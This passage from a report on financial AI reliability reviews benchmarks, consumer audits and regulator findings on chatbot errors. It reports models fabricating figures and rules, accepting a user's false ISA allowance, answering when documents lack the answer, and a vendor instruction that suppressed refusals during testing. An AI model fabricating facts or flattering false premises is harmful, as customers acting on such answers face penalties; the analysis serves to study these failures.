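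In a sample of 1,000 FinQA answers from Qwen3-8B, about 301 would be wrong. If staff checked the 200 answers that the probe ranks as most doubtful, they would catch about 135 of the errors (45%), compared with 111 if they ranked answers by P(True) and 60 if they chose at random. The 800 unchecked answers would still contain about 166 errors, a rate of 21%, so they would not be safe to send. For Llama, the probe caught 38% of errors, no more than a combination of the output signals did.

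### Which figures go wrong

The kind of calculation matters too. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with sentences from the 2024 annual reports of 453 large US companies, hiding one number in each, as in "revenue increased by ___ in 2024". The model had to restore the number from the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences. The researchers kept only the 2,406 numbers that three language models all judged recoverable. In a pilot with 300 numbers from nine companies, people made that judgement instead.

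The table gives error rates for three of the 16 models, with the pilot first and the main test second.

| What the answer requires | Number of items | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding one table cell | 212 / 1,606 | 3% / 8% | 6% / 9% | 34% / 65% |
| Comparing one measure across periods or categories | 58 / 635 | 9% / 6% | 12% / 10% | 64% / 59% |
| Combining two measures | 22 / 135 | 5% / 4% | 27% / 22% | 68% / 47% |
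| Combining three or more, or several steps | 8 / 10 | 25% / 10% | 63% / 70% | 100% / 90% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls systematically as calculations get more complex. The pilot mostly supports this, but the main test only partly does, because Llama made more errors finding a single cell than combining two measures, and Gemini showed no clear trend. The bottom row is based on 18 items in total. The selection also favours GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because those three models selected which numbers to keep before taking the test.

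In one item, the hidden number was the price a fund paid for 90% of a venture that paid $62.1 million for a shopping centre. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered $55.9 million, which is 90% of the purchase price. That answer is plausible but wrong, because a table showed that the centre carried a mortgage. Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated the total debt as $39.7 million, subtracted it from the purchase price and took 90% of the remaining $22.4 million, which gives the correct answer of $20.2 million.

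Many errors are simpler. Llama 3.3 70B often left out the scale, writing "$150" for "$150 million", and correcting this error alone would have raised its accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

Requiring models to quote their evidence does not remove such mistakes. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) had ten small open models answer 1,000 questions on recent US filings and quote the passage containing each figure. A program checked that the quotation was genuine and included the figure. Depending on the model, 36 to 151 answers in every 1,000 passed this check but gave a wrong value. Of these, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, and 30% came from the wrong column or period of the right line. For example, when asked for a nine-month change in Bank of America's derivatives, Qwen3.5-9B quoted the correct line of four figures but picked −2,874 instead of 3,145.

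Letting a model reason before answering reduced these errors. For gpt-oss-20b, for example, they fell from 112 to 56 per 1,000. Telling a model which check had failed and letting it try again never reduced them, and for four models it significantly increased them, because a model can find a line on its second attempt that happens to contain the same wrong figure.

In Wang's test, scale errors made up only 3% to 4% of confident errors on FinQA. This is far below Nandula's 57%, largely because Wang's program marked most scale errors as correct. Nandula's stricter rule better reflects customers' needs, since a customer would not accept £9 of interest as correct when the true figure is £900.

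### Larger and newer models

Firms are unlikely to build a customer assistant on an 8-billion-parameter model if they can afford a better one. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) tested 20 models, most of them much larger, on 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports from around the world. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy, 88.4%, compared with 82.8% for human annotators. The comparison favours the models, because their scores exclude questions where the search program failed to fetch the right passage, while the annotators had to find it themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 also graded most of the answers, including its own.

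Hallucination rates ranged from 0.08% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.0% for Mistral 3, although Mistral 3 was more accurate (81.3% against 76.6%). Spörer counts a figure as hallucinated only if the model invented it, so a real figure taken from the wrong year is an error but not a hallucination. A customer who is given last year's profit as this year's is still misinformed, so the 0.08% rate greatly understates how often Gemini gave false information.

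Some of the marking was debatable. Only 2 of the 20 models passed a question about Unilever's business segments, because the reference answer listed five areas for strategic growth. The report also named three formal reporting segments, which many investors would accept as the right answer.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six leading models of mid-2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model worked as an agent, searching a folder of invented finance and insurance documents to answer 41 questions, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, 11% to 17% of answers were wrong. Adding irrelevant documents raised the error rate to between 20% and 33%. With only the relevant documents, all six models correctly answered every question that needed just two linked look-ups. On questions that needed five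 look-ups in the full folder, accuracy ranged from 38% to 71%.

Sánchez's "confident wrong" rate counts only wrong answers given before the model used up its searches. Fable 5 had the lowest rate in the full folder, at 5.7%, but it ran out of searches in 55% of its attempts, and 22% of all its answers were wrong. The confident-error rates in Wang, Nandula and Sánchez are not comparable, because Wang defines confidence as agreement across repeats, Nandula as passing a quotation check, and Sánchez as answering before running out of searches.

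The leading models differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez also gave them a short quiz on images of charts and tables. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 98% confidence on average and was right 84% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98% and was right 97% of the time, while Fable 5 was underconfident, stating 89% and answering correctly 97% of the time. On the harder folder questions, though, Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

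These results show that better models still make errors when they have to assemble an answer from several documents. The exact error rates are uncertain because two of the 41 questions were defective, and Sánchez, who works for the AI company Toryx, found that several conclusions depended on the program used to mark the answers.

### Why training on financial text can make things worse

A firm might try to reduce errors by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on financial text. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tried this with Mistral 7B, an older open model. Each version of the model then summarised 240 passages, half of which contained no absolute amounts such as sums of money.

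Li and Liu sorted unsupported claims by how hard they are to detect. Overt claims attach a currency to a figure, such as "USD 1.3 billion", so a program can find them by searching for currency signs. Covert-explicit claims give a number without a currency, such as "3.3 billion", which a checker has to compare with the source. Covert-implicit claims contain no number, as in "maintained stable debt levels", and a checker has to understand the passage to detect them. The table shows the share of summaries in which the detection program flagged each kind.

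| Training added | Examples | Overt | Covert-explicit | Covert-implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Financial writing | 1,000 | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| More financial writing | 3,500 | 64.6% | 16.2% | 9.6% |
| Writing, financial questions and calculations | 3,500 | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

The overt column is the most reliable. The program missed almost half of the covert claims that human checkers found, and most of what it flagged in the original model's output was figures and phrases that the model had copied correctly.

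The tuned models had memorised standard phrases and figures. After training on 1,000 examples of financial writing, the model put "operating cash flow of USD" in 97% of its summaries and "USD 3.3 billion" in 37%, whatever the company. When one passage reported 142% growth in data-centre revenue but no dollar amounts, the tuned model's summary gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion and growth of 13%. Li and Liu argue that the training taught the model what a financial summary usually contains, but not when to leave a figure out. Poor arithmetic did not cause this. A version trained only on calculations improved at arithmetic, but adding calculations and financial questions to the writing examples increased overt fabrication.

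They put that increase at 26 percentage points by comparing the two versions trained on 3,500 examples. This is probably too high, because the version trained only on writing often got stuck repeating one sentence, which left it less room to invent figures. The increase is 8 points when measured against the version trained on 1,000 examples.

The training sets were small, synthetic and formulaic, so the study does not show that all financial fine-tuning has this effect. Firms can easily test any tuned model for this effect by asking it to summarise documents that contain no amounts and checking whether amounts appear in the summaries.

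### Badly worded questions and missing documents

Customers also write less carefully than the people who compile test sets. *Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) introduced FailSafeQA, which contains 220 questions and writing tasks based on annual reports, plus three rewrites of each: one with spelling mistakes, one with words missing and one in lay language. In the lay version, for example, "What is the primary reason for the revenue increase in 2017?" becomes "Why did the company make more money in 2017?"

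The better models of the time handled the altered questions well. OpenAI's o3-mini gave an acceptable answer to 98% of the original questions, 96% of the misspelled and incomplete ones, and 95% of those in lay language. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91% to 82% on lay language. Some of the drop on lay language may come from ambiguous wording, since "make more money" could refer to profit rather than revenue, and the two can change for different reasons.

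Models did much worse when they should have declined to answer. When the researchers left out the document or supplied an irrelevant one, o3-mini failed to decline properly in 41% of cases, GPT-4o in 53% and DeepSeek-R1 in 63%. Palmyra-Fin, a finance model made by Writer, the company that built the test, had the lowest failure rate, at 20%. All these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the comparison shows why accuracy on answerable questions is a poor guide to how often a model will answer when it should decline.

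The incomplete questions in FailSafeQA lack words, but the document still contains the answer. None of these tests measures how a model responds when the missing fact is available only from the customer or the account, such as which payment "Why was I charged £25?" refers to.

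## Audits of public chatbots on consumers' money questions

Several organisations have tested public chatbots with questions about personal finance, such as how to invest a tax-free allowance or trace a lost pension. The chatbots' answers are usually several paragraphs long, so a person has to judge them, and the testers have used very different marking rules. In 2026, one company reported that chatbots failed on 57% of its questions, while another reported that its own assistant got 99.4% right. Much of that gap comes from differences in the questions and the marking.

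### Saturn's test of 18 models

The largest of these audits is Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026). Saturn, a UK company that sells AI software to financial advice firms, put 121 questions to 18 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. The topics included debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. Saturn asked each question five times, which produced more than 10,000 answers.

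The results below are from Randall (2026), *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*. The averages exclude one model that its maker had retired.

| Group | Answers that failed |
| --- | --- |
| All 17 current models | 57% |
| Easiest questions (general knowledge, no calculation) | 46% |
| Hard questions (several parts, interacting tax rules, precise figures) | 88% |
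| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Best model: Claude Opus 5 with reasoning (paid) | 39% |
| Best free model: ChatGPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 56% |
| Worst free model: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% |

Paid models did better than free ones by 14 percentage points on average, but the choice of free model matters more, since the best and worst are 26 points apart. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Financial Times* coverage, reports that newer models generally did better than older ones. On hard questions, even Claude Opus 5 failed 67% of the time, and Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reports that some models failed on 99% of them.

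The 57% is an average across models (about ten free and seven paid, judging by the averages for each group), so it depends on which models Saturn chose. It does not estimate how often a typical user gets a bad answer, because some of these models have far more users than others.

The marking rule matters more. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of including each required item, and the items are independent. If a question has $k$ required items, the chance of passing is

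$$P(\text{pass}) = 0.9^k$$

This gives 53% for six items, 43% for eight and 12% for twenty, though these item counts are invented. Saturn's pass rates were 54% on the easiest questions, 43% overall and 12% on the hard ones. Hard questions are surely harder in other ways too, but a model equally reliable on every item could still produce Saturn's pattern if the hard questions had longer checklists.

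### What went wrong in the failed answers

Randall also reports the share of failures due to each of four types of fault. The last column below is each share multiplied by 57%, which assumes that the breakdown covers the same 17 models and puts each failed answer in one category.

| Main fault | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete in a way that no other category covers | 37.1% | 21.1% |
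| Required figure, limit or deadline missing | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Invented rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Out-of-date guidance | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| All other faults | 36.1% | 20.6% |

More than half of the failures were omissions. Some could be serious, since an answer that omits a tax deadline can cost a consumer as much as one that gives the wrong date. But an omission is a hallucination only if it makes a statement false, so the 57% is not a hallucination rate.

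Invented rules and out-of-date guidance together account for about 5% of all answers. The last row probably includes calculation mistakes, which are false statements, and missing risk warnings, which usually are not. If every fault in that row were a false statement, the total would be about 25%. So between about 5% and 25% of answers failed mainly because they said something false, well below the headline figure.

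*Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) reports that Claude made up a student loan exemption for graduates who move abroad. According to 金融界, Claude said borrowers could stop repaying once they had left the UK. In fact, borrowers abroad still owe repayments once their income passes a threshold for the country they live in. A graduate who trusted the answer might not notice the mistake for months, because foreign employers do not deduct repayments from wages as UK employers do. Meanwhile, the graduate would fall behind and could face penalties.

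In another answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 misstated a pension tax rule, and Chen reports that acting on the answer could have led to a £17,500 charge from HMRC, the UK tax authority. Neither Chen nor 金融界 identifies the rule. The figure is the possible cost of one error, so it is little help in estimating the usual cost.

Saturn has a commercial interest in these results. Its customers are human advisers, who compete with free chatbots, and Chen notes that Saturn has been pressing the FCA to regulate AI-generated advice. Baxter's *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* reports that the company was also due to launch a new AI system for advice firms in September 2026, the month of the report. Saturn's own staff chose the questions, wrote the required items and ran the test, though none of this shows that the marking was unfair. Chen says that more than a dozen other outlets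 independently corroborate the findings, but repeating Saturn's figures without rerunning its test adds no evidence.

### The two Which? tests

In September 2025, Which?, a UK consumer organisation, used a more lenient method to test six tools on 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, answered only 28 of them, so Which? marked 228 answers. Its experts rated each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included giving clear warnings.

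For the 2026 test, Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 common questions about personal finance. It replaced one of the criteria with "honesty" and gave up to 20 marks for each criterion. The table shows scores out of 100.

| Tool | 2025 overall (four topics) | 2026 overall (money only) | 2026 accuracy | 2026 honesty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 69 | 68 | 67 | 69 |
| Copilot | 68 | 66 | 66 | 69 |
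| Google AI Overviews | 70 | 63 | 61 | 69 |
| ChatGPT | 64 | 60 | 58 | 65 |
| Perplexity | 71 | 60 | 58 | 69 |
| Meta AI | 55 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Perplexity went from first place to joint last, but it did not necessarily get worse, because the topics and criteria changed between the tests and each tool answered each question only once. If a tool's marks typically vary by 15 points from one question to the next, its average over 15 questions has a standard error of about four points, which is larger than most of the gaps in the 2026 column.

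In its 2025 test, Which? asked chatbots how to invest "my £25k annual Isa allowance", a deliberate mistake, since the most a person could put into individual savings accounts (ISAs) in a year was £20,000. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure, and that Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000. ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the false figure and advised on the full £25,000. Anyone who followed their advice could have exceeded the limit by £5,000 and broken HMRC's rules.

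Meta AI had the lowest overall score in that test but still caught the mistake. One question asked once cannot establish how often any of these tools accepts a false premise, but a tool's overall score is a poor guide to how it will handle one.

In the 2026 test, ChatGPT named a product that did not exist when asked for the best savings rates. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. When Which? asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini answered that insurers look back over 60 to 180 days. That is a US practice, and UK insurers generally want to know about at least the past two to five years.

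Some answers were harmful even though they contained no false statements. In 2025, ChatGPT and Perplexity explained how to claim a tax refund and linked to both the free government service and companies that charge high fees for making the claim.

The tools did better on simple explanations. All five described the two main types of equity release, which lets older homeowners take money out of their homes, and Gemini scored 90. They were also fairly good at asking for missing details. When asked how much the user could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for both salary and deposit, while the two Google tools initially asked only for salary.

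Google objected that 15 queries were not a representative sample, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave different results in its own tests with web search switched on. Josh Wilson, who ran the 2026 test, responded to this kind of objection in a podcast interview for Rowe's *Can AI replace financial advice?* He argued that if Which? could get a bad answer, so could anyone, and that even one bad answer in 20 would put many people at risk. He is right about the risk, but the test cannot measure how common bad answers are. A Which? writer who asked ChatGPT the same savings question several times got different information each time.

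Which? sells memberships that include its money guidance. It presented the 2026 test as a contest between chatbots and its journalists, who also marked the answers.

### Different advice for different people

Many money questions have no single right answer, so auditors have tested whether chatbots answer them consistently. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes a University of Georgia study, published in June 2026, that gave three scenarios to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. A 30-year-old with a family and an income of $100,000 asks how much to keep in emergency savings, a 67-year-old retiree asks how fast to draw down retirement savings, and a cautious 30-year-old asks how to invest $300,000. The researchers then changed only the person's race or gender.

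All seven tools recommended withdrawing 4% a year in retirement, whoever was asking. They differed on the other two questions:

- **Emergency savings.** ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek told women and African Americans to save more than white people and men. Claude recommended $37,500 throughout, about $10,000 more than the average for the other tools.
- **Investments.** Meta AI gave women safer portfolios with fewer stocks, and DeepSeek told African Americans to hold no cash. Gemini suggested seeing a professional instead of giving an amount.

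The researchers considered the advice sound overall, so these results measure consistency and do not provide an error rate. Agreement between tools does not prove accuracy, because models that learned from similar text would probably repeat a common rule of thumb like the 4% figure whether or not it suited the retiree.

The differences by race and gender are harder to interpret. A chatbot can give the same person different amounts on different occasions, so a single pair of answers cannot separate the effect of race or gender from chance. Peat mentions no repeated runs. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) describes a stronger design for this purpose, in which three models each chose a conservative, balanced or aggressive portfolio for the same 1,000 invented investors. Because many characteristics vary across so many profiles, researchers can estimate the effect of each one separately.

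The way users write also changes the advice they get. In *AI Financial Advice*, a working paper co-written by Taha Choukhmane of the MIT Sloan School of Management, a representative sample of people wrote their own prompts to GPT-5.2. The model recommended different stock allocations to men and women. About two-thirds of that gap came from differences in what they wrote, and one-third from the gender label. MIT Sloan reports that women more often used words such as "family" and "grocery", while men more often used "strategy" and "crypto".

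People who had never used AI for financial advice wrote prompts that led to lower recommended saving rates. In the researchers' simulation, following that advice left them with almost $100,000 (6%) less at age 60 than people who had used AI for financial advice before. Auditors usually write clear and complete questions, so their results may be too optimistic for beginners.

The same study is more favourable to chatbots than the other audits. When the researchers simulated people following the advice for life, most ended up with more savings. The model did worse in harder situations. WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* reports that after a job loss, the model recommended spending cuts that the researchers considered too harsh and did not suggest using emergency savings. An audit that required every detail could fail much of this advice even though following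 it would leave people better off.

An audit that asks only one question can also fail to show that the right answer depends on facts the user has not mentioned. Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, told a chatbot that her husband was joining her firm and asked how to structure the business. It responded confidently that she needed an S corporation, a US company with certain tax advantages. After she added more information, it recommended a limited liability company instead. An auditor who marked only the first reply might have passed it, because nothing in her question ruled out an S corporation.

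The Georgia researchers teach financial planning, and their study appeared in a journal published by the Financial Planning Association, a professional body for planners. Their advice to consult a human planner is therefore in their profession's interest, though others can easily rerun their scenarios.

### A score of 99.4% on exam questions

SuperMoney (2026) tested Sense AI, the assistant in its own personal finance app. The company wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions covering the published syllabus for US certified financial planners and ran the full set seven times. The median score was 99.4%, and the assistant answered 988 questions correctly in every run. Its weakest subject was tax, at just under 98%.

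SuperMoney's assistant used Claude Opus 4.7 and retrieved planning guides that SuperMoney had written. The best performer on Saturn's questions, Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of them. It is a later model from the same company, so a better underlying model cannot explain SuperMoney's higher score. Retrieval may have helped, but SuperMoney did not publish a score for Claude Opus 4.7 without it.

The multiple-choice format probably explains much more, because each question supplies the right answer along with three wrong ones, and the assistant does not have to decide which rules, warnings and deadlines are relevant. ChatGPT might well have picked £20,000 from a list of four possible ISA allowances, but it accepted £25,000 when that figure appeared in a user's question.

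SuperMoney also wrote the questions and the guides that the assistant retrieved, so the guides could match these questions more closely than they would match a member's question. It compared the difficulty of its questions with a commercial practice exam, but has not published a score on that exam. SuperMoney says that the result may not predict accuracy in real conversations.

In trial runs with the model set to reason for longer, SuperMoney's assistant declined 3.7% to 11.2% of the questions as outside its scope. SuperMoney chose a medium setting and added what it calls an "evaluation-context instruction", after which the assistant declined no questions. The company says it tested the same system its members use, but members presumably do not send that instruction. The test therefore measures accuracy when the assistant answers every question, and does not measure how often the assistant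 wrongly refuses a member's question or properly declines one it cannot answer.

SuperMoney excluded six of the 7,000 replies because they contained no readable answer, but counting them as wrong would barely change the score. An average accuracy of 99.37% means the assistant gave about 44 wrong answers, all to the same 12 questions. It answered those questions 84 times in total, so it was wrong on more than half of the attempts. Some of these may be errors in the answer key. The rest are mistakes that asking again would often fail to expose, like many of the errors on company reports in Wang's tests.

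### Why the results are so far apart

The audits differ in almost every part of their design.

| Audit | Questions | Marking | Times asked | Tester's interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saturn | 121 open questions, UK | Pass only if every required item is present | 5 | Sells AI software to advisers |
| Which?, 2025 | 40 open questions, UK, four topics | Ratings on five criteria | 1 | Sells memberships with its own guidance |
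| Which?, 2026 | 15 open questions, UK | Marks out of 20 on five criteria | 1 | Same |
| Georgia, as described by Peat | 3 scenarios, US | Comparison between tools and users | No repeats mentioned | Authors teach financial planning |
| SuperMoney | 1,000 multiple-choice questions, US | Choice matches the answer key | 7 | Runs the assistant it tested |

If an answer got nine of ten required points right and omitted the tenth, Saturn would fail it, while Which? could give it about 18 marks out of 20 for accuracy and more for a clear layout. SuperMoney's format would not test for the omission. Equally good answers could therefore receive a score of 68 from Which? and a pass rate of 43% from Saturn, and subtracting either number from 100 does not give the chance of a false statement.

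Older tests have the same problem. Financial Reporter's *AI responds to 35% of financial queries incorrectly* covers a test of ChatGPT. Investing Insiders reports on another test, in which AI tools answered 56 of 100 questions correctly, gave misleading answers to 27 and got 17 wrong. The error rate is 17%, or 44% if misleading answers count as errors. Several mistakes were outdated figures, such as a weekly state pension of £185.15, which had not been correct since April 2023.

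Web search should help with such figures, but only if the tool finds a current page and identifies it as current. In the 2026 Which? test, tools that search the web still gave old tax rates, and some answers cited Reddit threads and YouTube videos. OpenAI's objection that search changes the results is reasonable, though a customer using the free version may not know whether search is on. Neither Randall nor Chen says whether Saturn allowed its models to search, so it is unclear how many of its out-of-date answers a search would have corrected.

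Repeated runs make an average more reliable, but they do not correct for a narrow set of questions or an odd marking rule. SuperMoney's seven scores all fell between 99.2% and 99.5%, which shows that its result is repeatable on those 1,000 questions, but not whether the questions resemble what members ask.

Each company's choices also suit its business. A strict marking rule makes general chatbots look worse, which helps a company that sells to human advisers. The company that runs an assistant benefits from multiple-choice questions, because they make the assistant look better. This is a good reason to look for someone with no stake in the outcome to re-mark the same answers under more than one rule.

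### The missing measurement of confidence

None of these audits reports a measurement of expressed confidence. Randall relays Saturn's observation that wrong answers came in the same authoritative tone as right ones, and Laughlin calls some of the advice overconfident, but these are impressions. The rate of confident errors cannot be calculated from these audits because none reports how many wrong answers expressed doubt.

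The honesty score in the 2026 Which? test did little to separate the more accurate tools from the less accurate ones. Four of the five tools scored 69% for honesty, while their accuracy ranged from 58% to 67%. The score also rates each tool as a whole, so a user could not use it to decide which answers to doubt.

General disclaimers have a similar weakness. A warning on every answer may make people more careful overall, but it cannot help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Wilson found that the tools fairly consistently warned that AI can make mistakes, and Chen reports that in October 2026 the FCA asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers".

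The marking rules can penalise useful doubt. Under Saturn's rule, an answer of "I don't know the current limit" fails just as an invented limit does, because both lack the required figure. Which? can give credit for a warning, but its published scores do not separate warnings on wrong answers from unnecessary warnings on right ones.

An auditor could collect the missing data with little extra work. After each response, the auditor could ask the model for the probability that the answer is correct, and a grader could record whether the original wording expressed any doubt. Saturn already has five answers to each question from each model, so it could also count how often a model repeats the same false rule in all five.

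The auditor would also have to decide what the probability refers to. A model could be right to put 95% confidence in each statement it makes and still fail Saturn's test because it left out a deadline. Comparing that 95% with a pass rate of 43% would make the model look badly overconfident when its fault was an incomplete answer. Each answer therefore needs separate marks for accuracy and completeness, with a separate confidence figure for each.

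## Records and cases from assistants in service

The auditors of public chatbots wrote their own questions, but customers supply the questions once a firm puts an assistant into service. The firm's logs, customers' complaints and legal claims then record some of what goes wrong. Published error rates from firms' logs are rare, so this section examines one set of figures from South Korea in detail.

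### A field test of a Korean assistant

*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) mainly presents a test of programs that detect hallucinations, but an appendix reports a field test of a financial chatbot already in service, which used retrieval grounding. The paper does not name the firm that ran the chatbot. Several of its authors work at KakaoBank, a Korean online bank.

Human assessors read 2,265 of the chatbot's answers and flagged 960 as errors. This was a broad category that took in hallucinations, mishandled attempts to manipulate the chatbot, answers that needed trimming and answers based on outdated documents. Of the flagged answers, 434 then went through a detailed manual inspection, which confirmed 224 (51.6%) as hallucinations. Applying that share to all 960 gives about 495 hallucinations, and the estimated rate is

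$$\frac{960}{2265} \times \frac{224}{434} \approx 0.424 \times 0.516 \approx 21.9\%$$

The estimate assumes that the 434 inspected answers were typical of all 960 flagged answers, but Cho and colleagues do not explain how the inspectors picked them. Picking at random would give a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points either way, while starting with the most suspicious answers would have pushed the estimate up. If the inspected answers were not typical, the rate could be anywhere from 9.9%, if none of the other 526 was a hallucination, to 33.1%, if all of them were.

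It also assumes that none of the 1,305 unflagged answers were hallucinations. That probably makes the estimate too low, because an assessor can miss a well-phrased hallucination. If 5% of those answers were hallucinations, the overall rate would rise by about three percentage points.

The table gives the breakdown by type. The last column applies the same extrapolation to each row.

| Type | What the chatbot did | Confirmed cases | Estimated share of all answers |
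| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unverifiable | Added details or opinions that the documents did not support | 82 | 8.0% |
| False acceptance | Answered although the documents did not contain the answer | 65 | 6.3% |
| Contradictory | Conflicted with the documents or with its own earlier replies | 45 | 4.4% |
| Irrelevance | Missed the point of the question or ignored one of its conditions | 21 | 2.1% |
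| False refusal | Declined although the documents contained the answer | 11 | 1.1% |

The estimate falls to about 19% without the rows for false refusals and irrelevant answers. A false refusal is a fault but not a false statement, and an irrelevant answer can be true. However, the assessors seem to have counted false answers based on outdated documents as a separate kind of error.

Invented details (73 of the 82 unverifiable answers) and false acceptances together made up 62% of the confirmed cases, while wrong numbers made up only 10%. Most laboratory tests on annual reports concentrate on wrong numbers, so they would miss many of these errors. False acceptances outnumbered false refusals by about six to one, which fits the theory that models learn to guess. But Cho and colleagues do not report how many questions lacked an answer in the documents, so readers cannot calculate how often the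 chatbot declined when it should have.

The same researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answer 404 prepared questions. A judging model found contradictory, unverifiable or irrelevant content in 3.5% of GPT-4o's replies and 5.2% of Gemini's. In the field test, those three types come to about 14.5%. The models, questions and marking all differ, so the gap has several possible causes, but a bank should not assume its assistant will do as well with customers as its model does on a benchmark.

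The 21.9% figure comes from one service running an unnamed model, so it isn't an industry rate. Cho and colleagues also call their evaluation an internal field test, so staff may have asked some of the questions.

### What bank customers complained about

Bank customers, who have no panel of experts to check the answers they get, report different faults. In June 2023, the CFPB used complaints from 2020 to early 2023 to describe how bank chatbots and similar services were failing people. Most of the complaints it quoted were about getting stuck. One person received a collection notice for a debt they said they did not owe, and the collector's chat kept directing them to log in to an account they did not have. A credit card customer who tried to pay on the due date got stuck in a loop with a virtual assistant and expected a late fee.

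Some chatbots respond only to particular words, so they could also fail to recognise when a customer raises a dispute that US law requires the financial firm to deal with. In one complaint, a chat agent said that a dispute was open and promised a provisional credit within 48 hours. Nobody had opened the dispute, and the next agent gave the same assurances. These agents may have been people working from a script, which the CFPB discussed as a problem alongside chatbots.

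The CFPB also warned about wrong answers, but its evidence for them came mostly from studies of general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard. This is unsurprising because customers know when they are caught in a loop, but may not find out that a confident answer was wrong until a fee or penalty arrives, if at all.

Suppose an assistant gives 20,000 wrong answers a year, one customer in ten notices the error, and one in twenty of those complains to a regulator. The regulator receives 100 complaints. If a new model gives as many wrong answers but customers notice only half as many, complaints fall to 50 and the assistant appears to have improved.

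Total complaint numbers also change for reasons unrelated to chatbots. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the bureau received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, and that it blamed abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers. The 2023 report is good evidence of the kinds of harm that occurred, mostly with older chatbots, but it did not count chatbot complaints and so cannot show how common those harms were.

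### What became of the US bureau's work

The 2023 report imposed no obligations on banks, but the Biden administration planned to add some. According to American Banker's *White House, CFPB take on 'ineffective, time-wasting chatbots'*, the plans announced in August 2024 included rules or guidance on when using chatbots is unlawful, and a rule that would let customers reach a person by pressing one button.

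The bureau changed direction in 2025. Covington's *Funding Haze and Deregulatory Pursuits* (2026) puts the bureau's staff at about 1,300 in early December 2025, down from 1,700, and lists its top priorities for 2026 as revising rules on equal credit opportunity, small-business lending data and personal financial data. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) says the bureau is concentrating on mortgage deregulation and reconsidering earlier rules instead of new consumer protection. In the CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* (2025), the bureau reports withdrawing nearly 70 guidance documents. It has also marked its press release about the chatbot report as archived content that may be outdated.

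On 14 August 2026, the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing the text of consumers' complaints, as reported in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations* (2026). It argued that these accounts were unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, and that publishing them needlessly harmed companies' reputations. The CFPB still collects complaints and has moved the texts already published to its freedom of information reading room.

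The bureau is right that such accounts cannot measure how well a company performs, but they can reveal a kind of failure that nobody was looking for, which is how the 2023 report used them. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*, notes that they had helped inform several investigations by the news organisation ProPublica. Outside researchers will now find it harder to learn what goes wrong as banks replace scripted chatbots with generative ones.

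California is taking over some of this work. PYMNTS's *California Moves Into Federal Consumer Protection Void Under Chopra* (2026) describes the state's plans, which involve Rohit Chopra, the CFPB's director when it published the chatbot report. A separate California law, AB 1609, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), companies with revenue above $500 million must connect a customer to a member of staff within 15 minutes or arrange a return call, and each violation can cost them up to $5,000. The deadline should help people stuck in loops, but it will do less about wrong answers, because a customer who believes a false answer has no reason to ask for a person.

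### The assistants inside TurboTax and H&R Block

In early 2024, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested the new assistants in two US tax programs, Intuit's TurboTax and H&R Block, and a tax manager helped him analyse the answers. Steinhardt (2024), in *Tech Columnist*, reports that the assistants were wrong or unhelpful as much as half the time.

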